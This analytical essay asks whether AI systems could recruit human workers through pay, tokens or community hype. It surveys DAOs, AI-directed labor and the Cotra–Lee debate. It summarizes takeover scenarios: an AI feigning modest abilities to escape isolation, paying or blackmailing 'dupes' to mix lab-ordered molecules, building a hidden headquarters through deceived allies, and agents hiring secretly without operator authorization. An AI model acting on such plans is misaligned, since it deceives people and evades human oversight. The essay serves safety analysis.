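# Could an AI system recruit willing human labor with tokens and community hype?

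## Why software might need human workers, and what recruiting them involves

How AI systems might recruit human workers is a topic in AI safety, the study of how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most AI systems have no body. They can write, calculate, send messages and, with access to an account, spend money, but they need someone else to do physical work. Some accounts of AI catastrophe treat this as a small obstacle because an AI could pay people, or issue its own digital currency and gather a crowd of enthusiasts around it. Whether that is true matters because what an AI could do in the world depends partly on whom it could get to work for it.

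Willing labor here means work that people choose to do without being threatened, whether for pay, a hoped-for gain or a sense of belonging. They may not know what the work is for.

The need for human labor is clearest in the industries that keep AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could be self-sufficient (able to keep running and growing if every person died), but neither thinks it is now. Lee's examples of work that needs people include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect it. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still leave 1% that requires a person on site, for example at a mine in Chile. Chip factories also depend on thousands of workers in Taiwan who know things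 about particular machines that no textbook contains. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra adds maintaining power systems and the buildings that house the chips. She and Lee also discuss laboratory research as work that a very capable AI might direct people and robots to do.

Employers with money cannot always find these workers. In *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (2026), Killian reported that a shortage of skilled workers could slow data center construction despite billions in funding. Three months later, in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) reported that the same projects were pushing up wages in the skilled trades and making construction labor scarcer for everyone else. An AI that needed electricians would be bidding against these lawful, well-funded firms.

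The need for human workers may also be temporary. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots will proliferate once AI can do the cognitive work that people do. If so, recruiting people matters for a period of unknown length, after an AI can plan large physical projects but before machines can carry them out.

### Who is doing the hiring

Suppose an advertisement offers 1,000 people the job of photographing one building each. Three quite different situations could lie behind it, and a person who answers it might not be able to tell which one applies.

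A company might give the job to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as posting a job or sending a payment, with little human input. The company is then the agent's principal, the person or organization the agent acts for. The agent spends the company's money, and the company can cancel the work. A photographer who wasn't paid would know to sue the company.

An agent might instead hire without authorization. Nobody asked for the photographs, or the operators asked for something else and the agent set up this job on the side. It then has to find money that its operators will not miss and keep the hiring out of their sight. Catastrophe scenarios mostly concern this situation. Cotra, for instance, allows that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. (The coercion falls outside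 willing labor; the manipulation may not.)

A person can also do the recruiting and use AI as a tool. A campaign organizer or a swindler, for example, chooses the purpose, and the AI writes the advertisements and answers the applicants.

Evidence about one of these cases only partly applies to another. If a company's agent fills 1,000 places in a day, that is good evidence that people will take a job from software, but much weaker evidence about an agent with no bank account and no firm behind it. Some cases are unclear, as when a principal gives such a loose instruction that the agent hires people nobody expected it to hire. A reasonable test is whether the principal can see the hiring and stop it.

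### The five jobs of a recruiter

Any recruiter, human or not, has to reach people, pay them, direct them, check their work and, if the work continues, keep them. A recruiter can be good at one of these and bad at another, as the 1,000 photographs show.

The recruiter has to get the offer in front of enough people. It can buy advertisements, post on a job site, or pay participants to bring in others, which is how multi-level marketing (MLM) grows. In an MLM company, participants earn from their own sales and from the sales of the people they recruit, so every seller has a reason to look for more sellers. If the rewards come mainly from recruiting and hardly at all from sales, it is a pyramid scheme and generally illegal. In theory, recruiting through participants can grow quickly. If one photographer brings in three others, each of those brings in three, and so on, there will be 1,093 people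 after six rounds, including the first photographer, if nobody declines.

The recruiter then has to pay the workers. At $5 a photograph, the bill is $5,000, which a company could easily pay but a program without a bank account would struggle to. A program could instead pay through a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions that grows in chunks called blocks. The computers that add the blocks, and the people who own them, are called miners, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Future of the Web Looks a Lot Like the Bitcoin Blockchain* explains. No bank keeps the record, so any person or program with the right cryptographic key can move the funds. Vitalik Buterin, who wrote the original code for the blockchain Ethereum, argued in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013) that an economic agent in theory needs only the capacity to think and the capacity to hold capital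 to survive in a market.

A recruiter could also pay in its own token. A token is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain, and its issuer can create it at almost no cost. An AI could create a million in an afternoon and promise each photographer a thousand. But the photographers can use them to pay for groceries only if somebody else wants the tokens, so the recruiter's main difficulty would be attracting interest in the token rather than raising money.

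Software can handle the payout too. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, explains it with a hiring example. A client locks $500 in the contract for a website. When the builder reports that the site is ready, the client can agree, and the contract releases the money. If the client disagrees, the two wait seven days and then a judge decides. The contract removes the risk that the client has no money or refuses to hand it over, but it can't assess whether the website is any good, so Buterin's example still needs a judge.

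Directing means telling people what to do in enough detail that they do it. Without direction, 40 people will photograph the cathedral and nobody will photograph the electrical substation. The recruiter can borrow from gig work, in which customers buy one task at a time, such as a ride or a food delivery, usually through an app. The apps rely on algorithmic management, in which software assigns the work, sets the price, collects the ratings and disciplines the worker, as a human manager once did. For the photographs, an app could give each person a pin on a map and raise the pay for any building that nobody takes. Cotra and Lee imagine much tighter control, with people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. But a director can only pass on information it has. An address is enough for a photographer, but the crucial knowledge for work in a chip factory may be something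 only the technician knows.

Verification, or checking that people did the paid work as asked, is the first hard step in the example. Buterin's 2013 essay distinguishes data that a computer can verify by calculation from data that it can't. A computer can confirm that a submitted number containing the digits 123456789 is prime, but no calculation will show whether a submitted temperature for Berlin is correct. A photograph can't be verified by calculation either, because it might show the right building and still come from an old album, a mapping website or an image generator.

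Buterin suggested establishing facts of this kind by asking many people and withholding payment from anyone whose answer differs from the majority's. Using three photographers per building would raise the bill from $5,000 to $15,000. The method also fails if one person runs all three accounts, and Buterin worried about this sort of attack, in which a single party poses as thousands of participants. The proposed remedy was to require every participant to put up money as a bond, which may suit people who run servers but would presumably deter most of those willing to take a picture for $5. Voting is also unreliable when the reporters have a stake in the answer. If miners reported Bitcoin's price to a system that issued more coins when the price was high, each would benefit from overstating the price, and honest miners would have to do the same or the network would reject their reports.

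Software tends to need people most for tasks that are hard to check. Buterin saw no difficulty in paying people to build the fastest possible mining machine, because speed is measurable. It is harder to decide how much a program should pay someone for discovering a new online service it could use. The essay proposed rewarding people coarsely, for instance by giving them a stake that gains value when the project does well, and leaving the finer adjustments to the community.

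A recruiter who wants a new picture of every building each week for a year has to keep or replace its photographers, which is hardly an issue for a single photograph. If a tenth of the photographers drop out every week, about 350 of the original 1,000 remain after ten weeks and about four after a year. To keep the number steady, the recruiter has to find 100 replacements a week throughout. A sense of belonging can slow these losses. Buterin observed that a "quasi-religion" had formed around Bitcoin, whose supporters worked to spread it, but he found it hard to imagine every such project attracting such a fervent following.

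Sign-ups, completed work and retention need separate counts. If 1,000 people sign up, 600 send a picture and 480 of the pictures pass the check, "1,000 recruits" is accurate even though less than half the job is done.

### Where the idea came from

People were designing software that would hire humans well before AI agents could do it. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the idea of a program that funds itself with the bitcoin it earns to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz, which the programmer Gregory Maxwell then developed. Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011) sketched a file-storage service that would rent its own servers, charge its customers and use the profits to start copies of itself. It would pay people for skills it lacked. For example, it could order graphic designs through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then show different designs to different visitors and keep whichever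 worked better, without understanding design.

Finding new places to run was harder. In Maxwell's solution, the program would invite proposals from people who knew of a suitable hosting company. Because it could not tell a good proposal from a bad one, it would make the proposer put up the full cost of the new copy and a bit more. It would then test the copy, send it customers gradually, and repay the proposer with interest only after the copy had proved itself, so a cheat would lose money. Using incentives to verify proposals this way works only for people who have capital and are willing to risk it.

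By 2014 Buterin was calling such things decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO, which he summarized as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", exists on the internet and runs by itself but relies heavily on hiring people to do what it cannot.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Ralph Merkle, the cryptographer who invented the data structure at the core of both Bitcoin and Ethereum. *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (Merkle, 2016) mostly proposes running a government by betting markets, but a short passage describes Bitcoin as a new form of life. "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive," Merkle wrote. Merkle added that anyone could create other digital life forms, which could pay people in cryptocurrency for anything they were willing to do in return. If people stopped wanting its service, however, such a life form would run out of money to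 pay them and die.

The remark is right about Bitcoin, within limits. The system does pay miners for adding blocks, and its software can check their work by calculation, which makes verification easy. Some of Buterin's contemporaries objected that Bitcoin does not hire anyone except its miners. Merkle's further claim that nobody can change or interrupt it is too strong. In March 2013 two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed about a block, and the record split in two for about six hours. As Buterin recounts, the operators of the large mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards) kept Bitcoin running by meeting in an online chat and agreeing which branch to abandon, though no payment rule required them to. CoinDesk's *The Inventor of the Merkle Tree Wants DAOs to Rule the World* (2016) recounted that within weeks of Merkle's paper, someone exploited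 the rules of the first large DAO and drained much of a fund once worth over $150 million.

A sculpture called Plantoid, which debuted in 2015, had by then put the hiring idea into physical form. The legal scholar and artist Primavera De Filippi created it with collaborators. It is a metal plant with a bitcoin wallet, and its leaves unfurl when visitors send it money. De Filippi described the rest of the cycle to Verbist (2017), in *Primavera De Filippi*. Once the plant has collected enough, it opens a call for bids from artists and programmers to make its successor. Because the sculpture cannot judge artistic merit, the donors vote on the bids, with votes in proportion to their gifts. The winners receive all of its bitcoin as their commission. According to *plantoid*, by De Filippi, Bovill and colleagues, the money pays people to design a new plant, gather the materials and weld them together.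 The artists also earn a share of the tips to their own plant and to its descendants, which gives them a reason to care how the whole line does.

Plantoid's software did little of the work involved in the five jobs. It could hold money and pay it out, but donors did the judging, and according to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce*, the art collective behind the project had found the people whom the contract would commission. At that point, the first sculpture had taken in $3.38 in online tips. Gazelli Art House lists the project as ongoing, with smart contracts on Ethereum. The project shows that a contract can commission human work, but only on a scale so small that almost nothing could go wrong.

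Most DAOs ended up with humans at the center. The glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* notes that the term now usually refers to organizations that people set up through smart contracts. The dominant kind is a pot of money whose token holders vote on how to spend it. Buterin considers that model inefficient, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*.

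Neither Maxwell's program nor De Filippi's sculpture could read a proposal and judge whether it was any good. Current AI agents can, and they can also answer an applicant's questions and notice that a photograph shows the wrong building. That makes directing people much easier and checking their work somewhat easier, though an agent still cannot be sure from a convincing photograph that anyone went there and took it.

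## The case that an AI could easily gather a human workforce

People who think an AI could easily find human workers imagine it needing very different numbers of them. In the older stories, it needs one person for an afternoon. In more recent arguments, it gathers a circle of allies or directs most of the manual workers in an economy. Finding one willing stranger on the internet is easier than staffing a construction industry, so how plausible each version is depends partly on how many people the AI needs and what they would have to do.

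### Stories that need only a few people

The smallest workforce appears in an old story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In the version in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold well enough to design molecules that do particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and ship them by FedEx, some within 72 hours. It then finds at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into receiving the vials and mixing them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, the AI's first step toward much greater physical power.

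The blackmailed version of this helper isn't willing labor, but the other two versions are, and so are the laboratory staff, who fill an order for the usual fee without knowing what it is for. Most of a recruiter's five jobs hardly arise here. The AI has to reach one person, pay once and send a recipe. It doesn't need to keep anyone, and it can tell that the helper did the work if the machine functions. The difficult part of the story is the science, because the helper is no use if the AI can't design the molecules.

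Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar use of paid helpers. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *Nick Bostrom* (2018), the AI in this scenario pretends to have modest abilities and manipulates people into making supposed improvements that actually release it from isolation. It gathers resources by "employing online humans as paid dupes" and by secretly hacking computer systems, including automated laboratories. The dupes are also willing labor, though the AI needs fewer of them as it takes over more automated laboratories.

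Both stories assume an AI far more capable than any person. Someone who doubts that such an AI is possible, or that it could invent new technology with so little physical work, can dismiss both stories without taking a view on whether people would help.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to avoid that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argued that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous because there could be so many of them. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and left why they would do so for later essays.

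The case starts with a calculation by Karnofsky, who supposed that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do. He estimated that training it would take about 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The computing power used to train the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equivalent to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

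The copies might then earn money by trading in financial markets, writing software or doing research, and spend it on more hardware to run more copies. Trading and software look like the quickest sources of income. A new drug or machine brings in little until somebody has built it, tested it and got it past a regulator, and much of that work requires people.

At this point the AIs are vulnerable because people can switch off the servers they run on. So they need what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They recruit human allies to get it. As ways to recruit them, Karnofsky listed manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and also genuine promises, in which the AIs say they expect to end up in charge and "we'll treat you better when we do."

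The AIs give their human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property for a headquarters. Because the headquarters officially belongs to people, the authorities would find it hard to detect. It grows as the AIs earn more, buy more computing power and build factories. Eventually it has enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it.

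Karnofsky also considered a world with very few human-level AIs, in which a single AI could hack into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit "a few human allies" and start earning money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting computers to trade stocks.

Only some of these steps depend on willing labor.

| Step | What the AIs need from people | Is it willing labor? |
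|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Customers or trading partners, and an account to receive the money | Mostly not; these are ordinary buyers and sellers |
| Renting servers | Often nothing, since an AI can pose as a customer online | No |
| Signing contracts | Someone who will accept a digital signature and a bank or cryptocurrency payment | No, though the contract may be for labor |
| Hiding on a company's own servers | Nothing, if the AIs can find security holes | No |
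| Holding property in human names | Some allies | Yes if they act for money or a promise, no if they act under threat |
| Controlling political leaders or chief executives | A few people in key positions | No; Karnofsky has threats in mind |
| Building factories, robots and weapons | Many workers, until robots can do the job | Yes, and most of them need not know the purpose |

Most of the work is in the last row, which Karnofsky mentions only in passing when he remarks that "unwitting, or allied" people might manufacture robots with hidden controls. This gap may be smaller than it appears. An ally with money can hire a building contractor, whose electricians then have a human client, a contract and a wage, as on any other job. The AIs would have to persuade only the ally. But they could build no faster than other rich clients, who already have trouble finding enough electricians for data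 centers.

Karnofsky gave no estimate of how many people would agree to become allies. The argument relies on the AIs contacting a great many people. Suppose one person in 10,000 would accept. Millions of AI copies could easily write to a million people and recruit 100 allies, which is plenty for renting warehouses. The other 999,900 would have heard the offer and turned it down, and any of them might report it. The AIs could avoid this problem with an innocent-sounding job offer, but not with an honest promise of a privileged place under AI rule. To accept that promise, a person would also have to believe that the AIs will win and that they will keep their word afterward, when no court could make them.

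Karnofsky described these scenarios as speculative examples and did not want readers to depend on any one of them. His broader argument was that we should be worried if a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, and that a large population of AIs without bodies would be in much the same position. This analogy is a good answer to the view that having no body makes an AI harmless, since people already take jobs from employers they have never met. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would take jobs from such AIs.

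### Kaufman's "teleoperated humans"

The allies Karnofsky describes mostly lend the AIs their names and sign for property. *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), by the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman, is about people who supply the physical work. Kaufman expects computers to direct people on a large scale before robots are good enough to replace them. He calls this "teleoperating" people and expects it to change the physical world greatly and quickly.

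Satellite navigation is his everyday example. The driver picks a destination, the device chooses the route, and the driver steers and deals with whatever happens on the road. It came early because so many people drive that it was worth a lot of human effort to build, and because a computer with live traffic data chooses routes better than a person with a good memory. But navigation software can't guide someone who has never driven, because driving happens too fast, mistakes can kill people, and a driver can't always stop safely to wait for the next instruction.

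Kaufman's other example is a music program he had written for the Mac, called Whistle Synth. He asked the AI system Claude Code to walk him through getting it into Apple's App Store. The AI worked out what Apple required, changed the program to comply, built it and gave him instructions, down to which button to click. It also gave him three jobs that it could not do or that he was better placed to do: a physical one (recording a demonstration video, which involved whistling), a legal one (registering as a Mac developer) and an intellectual one (tidying the app's description). Apple accepted the program in the first round without comments. Kaufman, an amateur at Mac software, thinks he could not have managed this before AI.

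He found the work "relatively mindless" and made no effort to learn from it, though he paid enough attention to avoid doing anything stupid. He expects people to pay even less attention when systems are more capable. Workers who follow instructions one button at a time may therefore have little idea what they are working for.

The example is weak evidence about recruitment, though. Kaufman wanted the app published, so nobody had to find him, pay him or keep him interested. The AI was working for him, even as he carried out its instructions. The example does show that an AI can direct a willing person through an unfamiliar process with strict rules, and that Apple's reviewers found nothing to object to in the result.

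Kaufman expects the practice to spread first to work where the movements are simple, the timing isn't critical and employers pay mainly for knowledge and judgment. He thinks most people could do most of an electrician's work with an expert looking over their shoulder, and points out that apprentices learn the trade in much this way. Mechanics, inspectors and healthcare technicians are similar. Glasses with built-in cameras would let an AI see what the worker sees. (An electrician can also take the pliers out of an apprentice's hand, which an AI in a pair of glasses can't, so the comparison is a bit generous.)

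Novices directed by the AI might do 90% of a trade's work while some of the former professionals handle the other 10%, provided the two are easy to separate. Regulation would determine which trades adopt this arrangement first. Kaufman expects heating and air-conditioning technicians, who typically need no license, to come before electricians, who need one. Surgeons would come last, because their work is licensed, heavily regulated, fast-paced and dangerous to get wrong.

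Probably the best argument that recruiting would get easier is that an AI could supply the knowledge workers lack. A recruiter who needs qualified electricians has to bid for a small number of people who already have plenty of offers. If workers can get that knowledge from an AI, the recruiter can consider anyone with steady hands and a free week, which is a vastly larger group. Licensing limits the gain, because someone who wires a building by following an AI's instructions still isn't a licensed electrician.

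Kaufman imagines an enthusiastic startup founder directing AIs that direct employees, or people using AI to automate parts of their own jobs, so his account doesn't require a rogue AI. AI agents can also look for workers themselves, on a small scale, through sites such as Rentahuman.ai, which The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described as probably a joke.

Kaufman expects teleoperation to be very productive but thinks it would be mostly bad, mainly because it would speed up AI development. If AIs can get physical work done through people, advances in AI will lead to further advances sooner, and society will have less time to decide what to do about them. Companies would also be more likely to deploy immature technology widely, and he thinks that, at worst, such haste could lead to AI killing everyone. He is mainly worried about the effects of lawful, profitable cooperation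 on a large scale, rather than a conspiracy of workers.

It is uncertain how long the period in which AI directs human workers would last. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, predicted that within the year researchers would test many large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, as robot controllers. Researchers used to think that these models reacted too slowly and understood space and physical causes too poorly, but Isola reports that these limitations are "starting to melt away". *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* argues that an AI able to do remote work could probably operate robots as well. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which would end this period, is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never arrive.

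Even if software learns to control robots very soon, somebody still has to build the robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimated that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, and that making millions would take years even after someone perfected the design. During those years, people would be the cheapest available source of physical labor.

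### Could directed workers produce ten times as much?

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimate that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They describe manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watches, advises each of them in real time, improves the process across the whole factory and coordinates large projects. They published the estimate as a "rough research note" and said they had less confidence in its methods than usual.

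It comes from multiplying three factors.

The first is a roughly twofold gain from more productive workers. American laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, which suggests that some are worth twice as much as others. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation (a measure of how widely workers vary) above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, who outperforms more than 99.8% of colleagues, produces 1.6 times the average. The equivalent figure from a second study is 1.9. The estimate assumes that AI direction could bring nearly everyone up to about this level.

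Better-run organizations contribute a roughly threefold productivity gain, based on a comparison of top firms with average ones. Davidson and Hadshar looked at firms two standard deviations above the mean, which were between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as average in the three papers they used. They stopped at two standard deviations because top firms owe part of their productivity to better equipment, and good planning can't quickly replace old equipment.

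The remaining factor of about 2 comes from having more manual workers. As AI takes over office work, office workers move into physical jobs.

Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which they round to about 10. The result depends heavily on the inputs. It is about 2.6 (1.5 × 1.7) with the low ends of the ranges and no office workers changing jobs, and about 15 with the high ends. There may also be some double counting, since top firms are presumably productive partly because they employ good workers. Some plants would also gain little from better direction, since many metal and chemical works already run day and night and their furnaces and reactors limit output more than their staff do.

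Critics have also argued that the first factor is too low. The calculation assumes that productivity follows a bell curve, with almost no workers many times better than average. If productivity is fat-tailed, meaning that a few people outperform the rest by enormous margins, lifting everyone to the level of the best would bring a much larger gain. The critics argue that the usual studies miss this because they count things like dishes cooked, which can't vary much between cooks, and leave out consistency, quality and whether the work still goes well at a larger scale.

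*How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an evidence review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, finds that the answer depends on the work. Among founders in the startup program Y Combinator, about 1% hold 80% of the total equity. In many regular jobs, the top 10% of workers account for about a quarter of output and the top 1% for 3–4%. Extreme differences tend to appear where people work autonomously on complex problems, where success attracts more success, and where output has no ceiling. Unlike a bricklayer, who has to build every wall, a writer can sell another million copies of a book without writing it again.

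This favors Davidson and Hadshar on the shape of the distribution, and the critics had no data showing fat tails among manual workers. But on the same figures, a factor of 2 could still be too low. If the top 1% produce 3–4% of output, each of them produces three to four times the average. Some of that difference is probably luck, which direction can't pass on to others, and coaching probably couldn't make everyone a top performer.

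An AI's direction can also matter more than the output counts suggest. Some jobs succeed only if every step does, which 80,000 Hours calls "o-ring production", after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a job with 20 steps, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole job correctly about 36% of the time. If an AI watching through a camera raises the rate for each step to 99%, the worker completes the job correctly about 82% of the time, which more than doubles the number of jobs that don't need redoing.

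All of this concerns what people could produce once they cooperate. It assumes they can be recruited, most plainly in the factor for additional workers. Office workers who lose their jobs might refuse manual work, retire early or live on benefits, and without them the estimate falls from 12 to 6. The other factors depend on workers accepting a camera and constant instructions from an AI. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the speed of the change depends on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors", but they don't estimate how many people would agree to do the work.

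Higher productivity could help an AI recruit workers by letting it pay them more. If an AI's direction doubles what a $20-an-hour laborer produces, and the product still sells at the same price, an employer could offer nearly $40 an hour without losing money. Many people would take instructions through an earpiece for that wage. But any other employer with access to similar AI could make the same offer. An agent hiring without authorization would attract workers this way only if it directed them better than its lawful competitors could, or was willing to overpay.

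## The case that people would not go along, and the case for lawful hiring

Timothy B. Lee takes roughly the view that an AI might not find enough workers even if it could pay and direct them well. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI startup Mechanize, thinks an AI might have no reason to hide that it was hiring, since even one whose goals differ from people's would usually do better by working and trading than by trying to seize power.

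### How many people would an AI need?

Lee set out his view while debating self-sufficient AI, a milestone that Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* as a clearer target for forecasts than "artificial general intelligence". Self-sufficient AI could keep copying itself even if no people were alive. The milestone includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that the AIs depend on, so skill alone isn't enough. If AIs knew how to maintain a power plant but still relied on people to do it, and those people died, the electricity might fail before the AIs could get robots into place.

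Cotra chose this milestone because her work concerns whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. A takeover that left people alive would require less. She thinks AIs could plausibly hold lasting control of the world while people still did key physical jobs. That kind of takeover would depend on how many people the AIs still needed and whether any willing person could do the work.

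Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive by early 2036 and might arrive within five years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Part of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from the number of robots each has in mind. Suppose factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After nine years they will have built about 5 million, which fits Cotra's remark that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion robots, which would take roughly five to eight years longer. This also assumes that the robots keep working, and Lee's main worry is that they won't. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would get little work done.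 Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, although the company he visited has grown a great deal.

Cotra then asked about a weaker milestone, an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces. Lee accepted the idea in principle. He said that an AI model with willing human bodies could make all the high-level decisions for a society, and that this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people.

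Lee argued against the smaller figure. If a thousand people were enough, he said, the AI could replace them with bad robots that broke down once a week and were constantly repaired or replaced, so it would hardly need people at all. Cotra replied that she was imagining millions of robots with a few thousand people working around the edges, like the staff who pick things up and put them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee still thought this was too few, because the leftover jobs are spread across the world and somebody has to be at each site. He was unsure of the total but said it could be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

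Cotra and Lee nearly agree about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. They disagree about how fast that number will fall. She expects companies to automate physical work and AI research at the same time, and to train AIs on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers because doing so would be profitable. If companies don't do this, she thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Binder goes further and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez mentions a possible step toward a robot economy in which superintelligent AIs coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

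Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job, and companies to hire people for the rest while expanding production. The number of workers then might not fall, even though people do a smaller share of the work. If each product takes 1% of the human labor it used to, but factories make 100 times as many products, they need as many people as before.

The size of the workforce matters because it determines how unusual the recruits can be. Cotra wants researchers to track whether AIs need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, since at the low end a few coerced people or "willing defectors" could make a takeover possible. The world has around 5 billion people of working age. An AI would have to recruit one in 5 million of them to get 1,000 workers, but about one in 170 to get 30 million, and many of those would have to live near a particular mine or power line. If the offer somehow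 reached everybody and one person in 10,000 accepted, the AI would have half a million workers, which is 500 times the 1,000 in Cotra's smallest case but less than 2% of 30 million.

### Would they accept the job?

Lee doesn't think people would put up with being told exactly what to do through an earpiece, and he hopes they wouldn't. He gave no evidence for this judgment in the debate, but there is some. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 US adults, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% said they would be willing. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people more willing. According to HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust*, the answers were similar across generations, income levels and types of job, and 82% of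 Gen Z, the group most fluent with AI tools, were unwilling.

The poll supports Lee less than it appears to. Fifteen percent of American adults is about 40 million people, which is a large pool even by his standards. The question didn't mention pay, and someone who refuses an AI supervisor in a telephone survey may accept one for twice their current wage, or if they need money for rent. But the question was about an ordinary job, so we can infer very little from it about how many people would work for an AI that was trying to rule them.

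An AI may also be a poor recruiter. In the comments under an article in Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, Lee appears to have replied that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the person talking to them, preferably face to face. An AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anyone. According to another reply, if several employees start receiving weirdly specific questions from a stranger, their company will probably notice and tell staff to stop answering. A skeptical reader asked in response whether large organizations had really proved so good at resisting phishing, in which criminals send messages while posing as someone trustworthy.

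Having no friends would be a serious handicap for an AI that wanted loyal allies, because allies must believe its promises and take risks for it. It matters much less for hiring, because people take jobs mainly for the wage.

The argument that people would refuse has a bigger problem, which is that the tens of millions of people who sustain today's AIs already have jobs, and they go to work without asking whether they approve of AI. If an AI gained control of a mining company by quietly directing its executives, the miners would see the same supervisors and the same paychecks. They would have nothing new to refuse until the AI changed their work or they found out who was in charge. Lee's doubts are stronger about a society in which everyone can see that the AI rules than about the years before that, when the AI would be one more customer or employer.

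### Barnett's argument that lawful work pays better

Barnett begins by distinguishing two reasons an AI might do what a person wants. It might share the person's values, or it might be getting something in return. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could do accounting for a wage and spend the wage on paperclips. It would do the accounting well even though it doesn't care about the client, and both sides would be better off.

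A more capable AI could simply earn more. It would have to compare what it could get by working within the law with what it could get by trying to take over. Even a successful takeover could leave it worse off than lawful work would, because fighting uses up resources, even against a weak opponent. The attempt might also fail, and then people could shut the AI down. Somebody could expose the plan early, and Barnett argues that this becomes more likely with every ally the AI has to recruit.

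Barnett also doubts that any single AI would be in a position to try. Power and wealth tend to be unequally distributed among people, companies and countries, but one party rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. If many AIs of similar strength exist, each has reason to value laws that stop the others from stealing. Each will also become obsolete oneday, so it may not want to establish a custom of robbing those who can no longer defend themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AIs would keep to a "Synthetic Social Contract" partly because it protected them from one another.

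This implies that a capable AI would recruit people much as a company does and would not need a secret following. It would advertise openly and pay on time, and its workers could sue it.

Suppose an AI can get 30 units of whatever it wants by lawful work, while a takeover would bring 100 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the AI cares only about the average result, a takeover is worth trying when its chance of success is above 30%. Needing human allies lowers that chance, which favors lawful work. But if a successful takeover would also bring the resources of space, for a total of 100,000 units, any chance above 0.03% is enough. Barnett could answer that a lawful AI would share in that growth too, so lawful work would bring more than 30 units, and that a risk-averse AI would want much better odds. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on how much more a successful takeover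 would bring than lawful work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to seek power becomes much more complicated. Needing tens of millions of human workers would make a takeover harder, so if Lee is right about the number, Barnett's case gets stronger.

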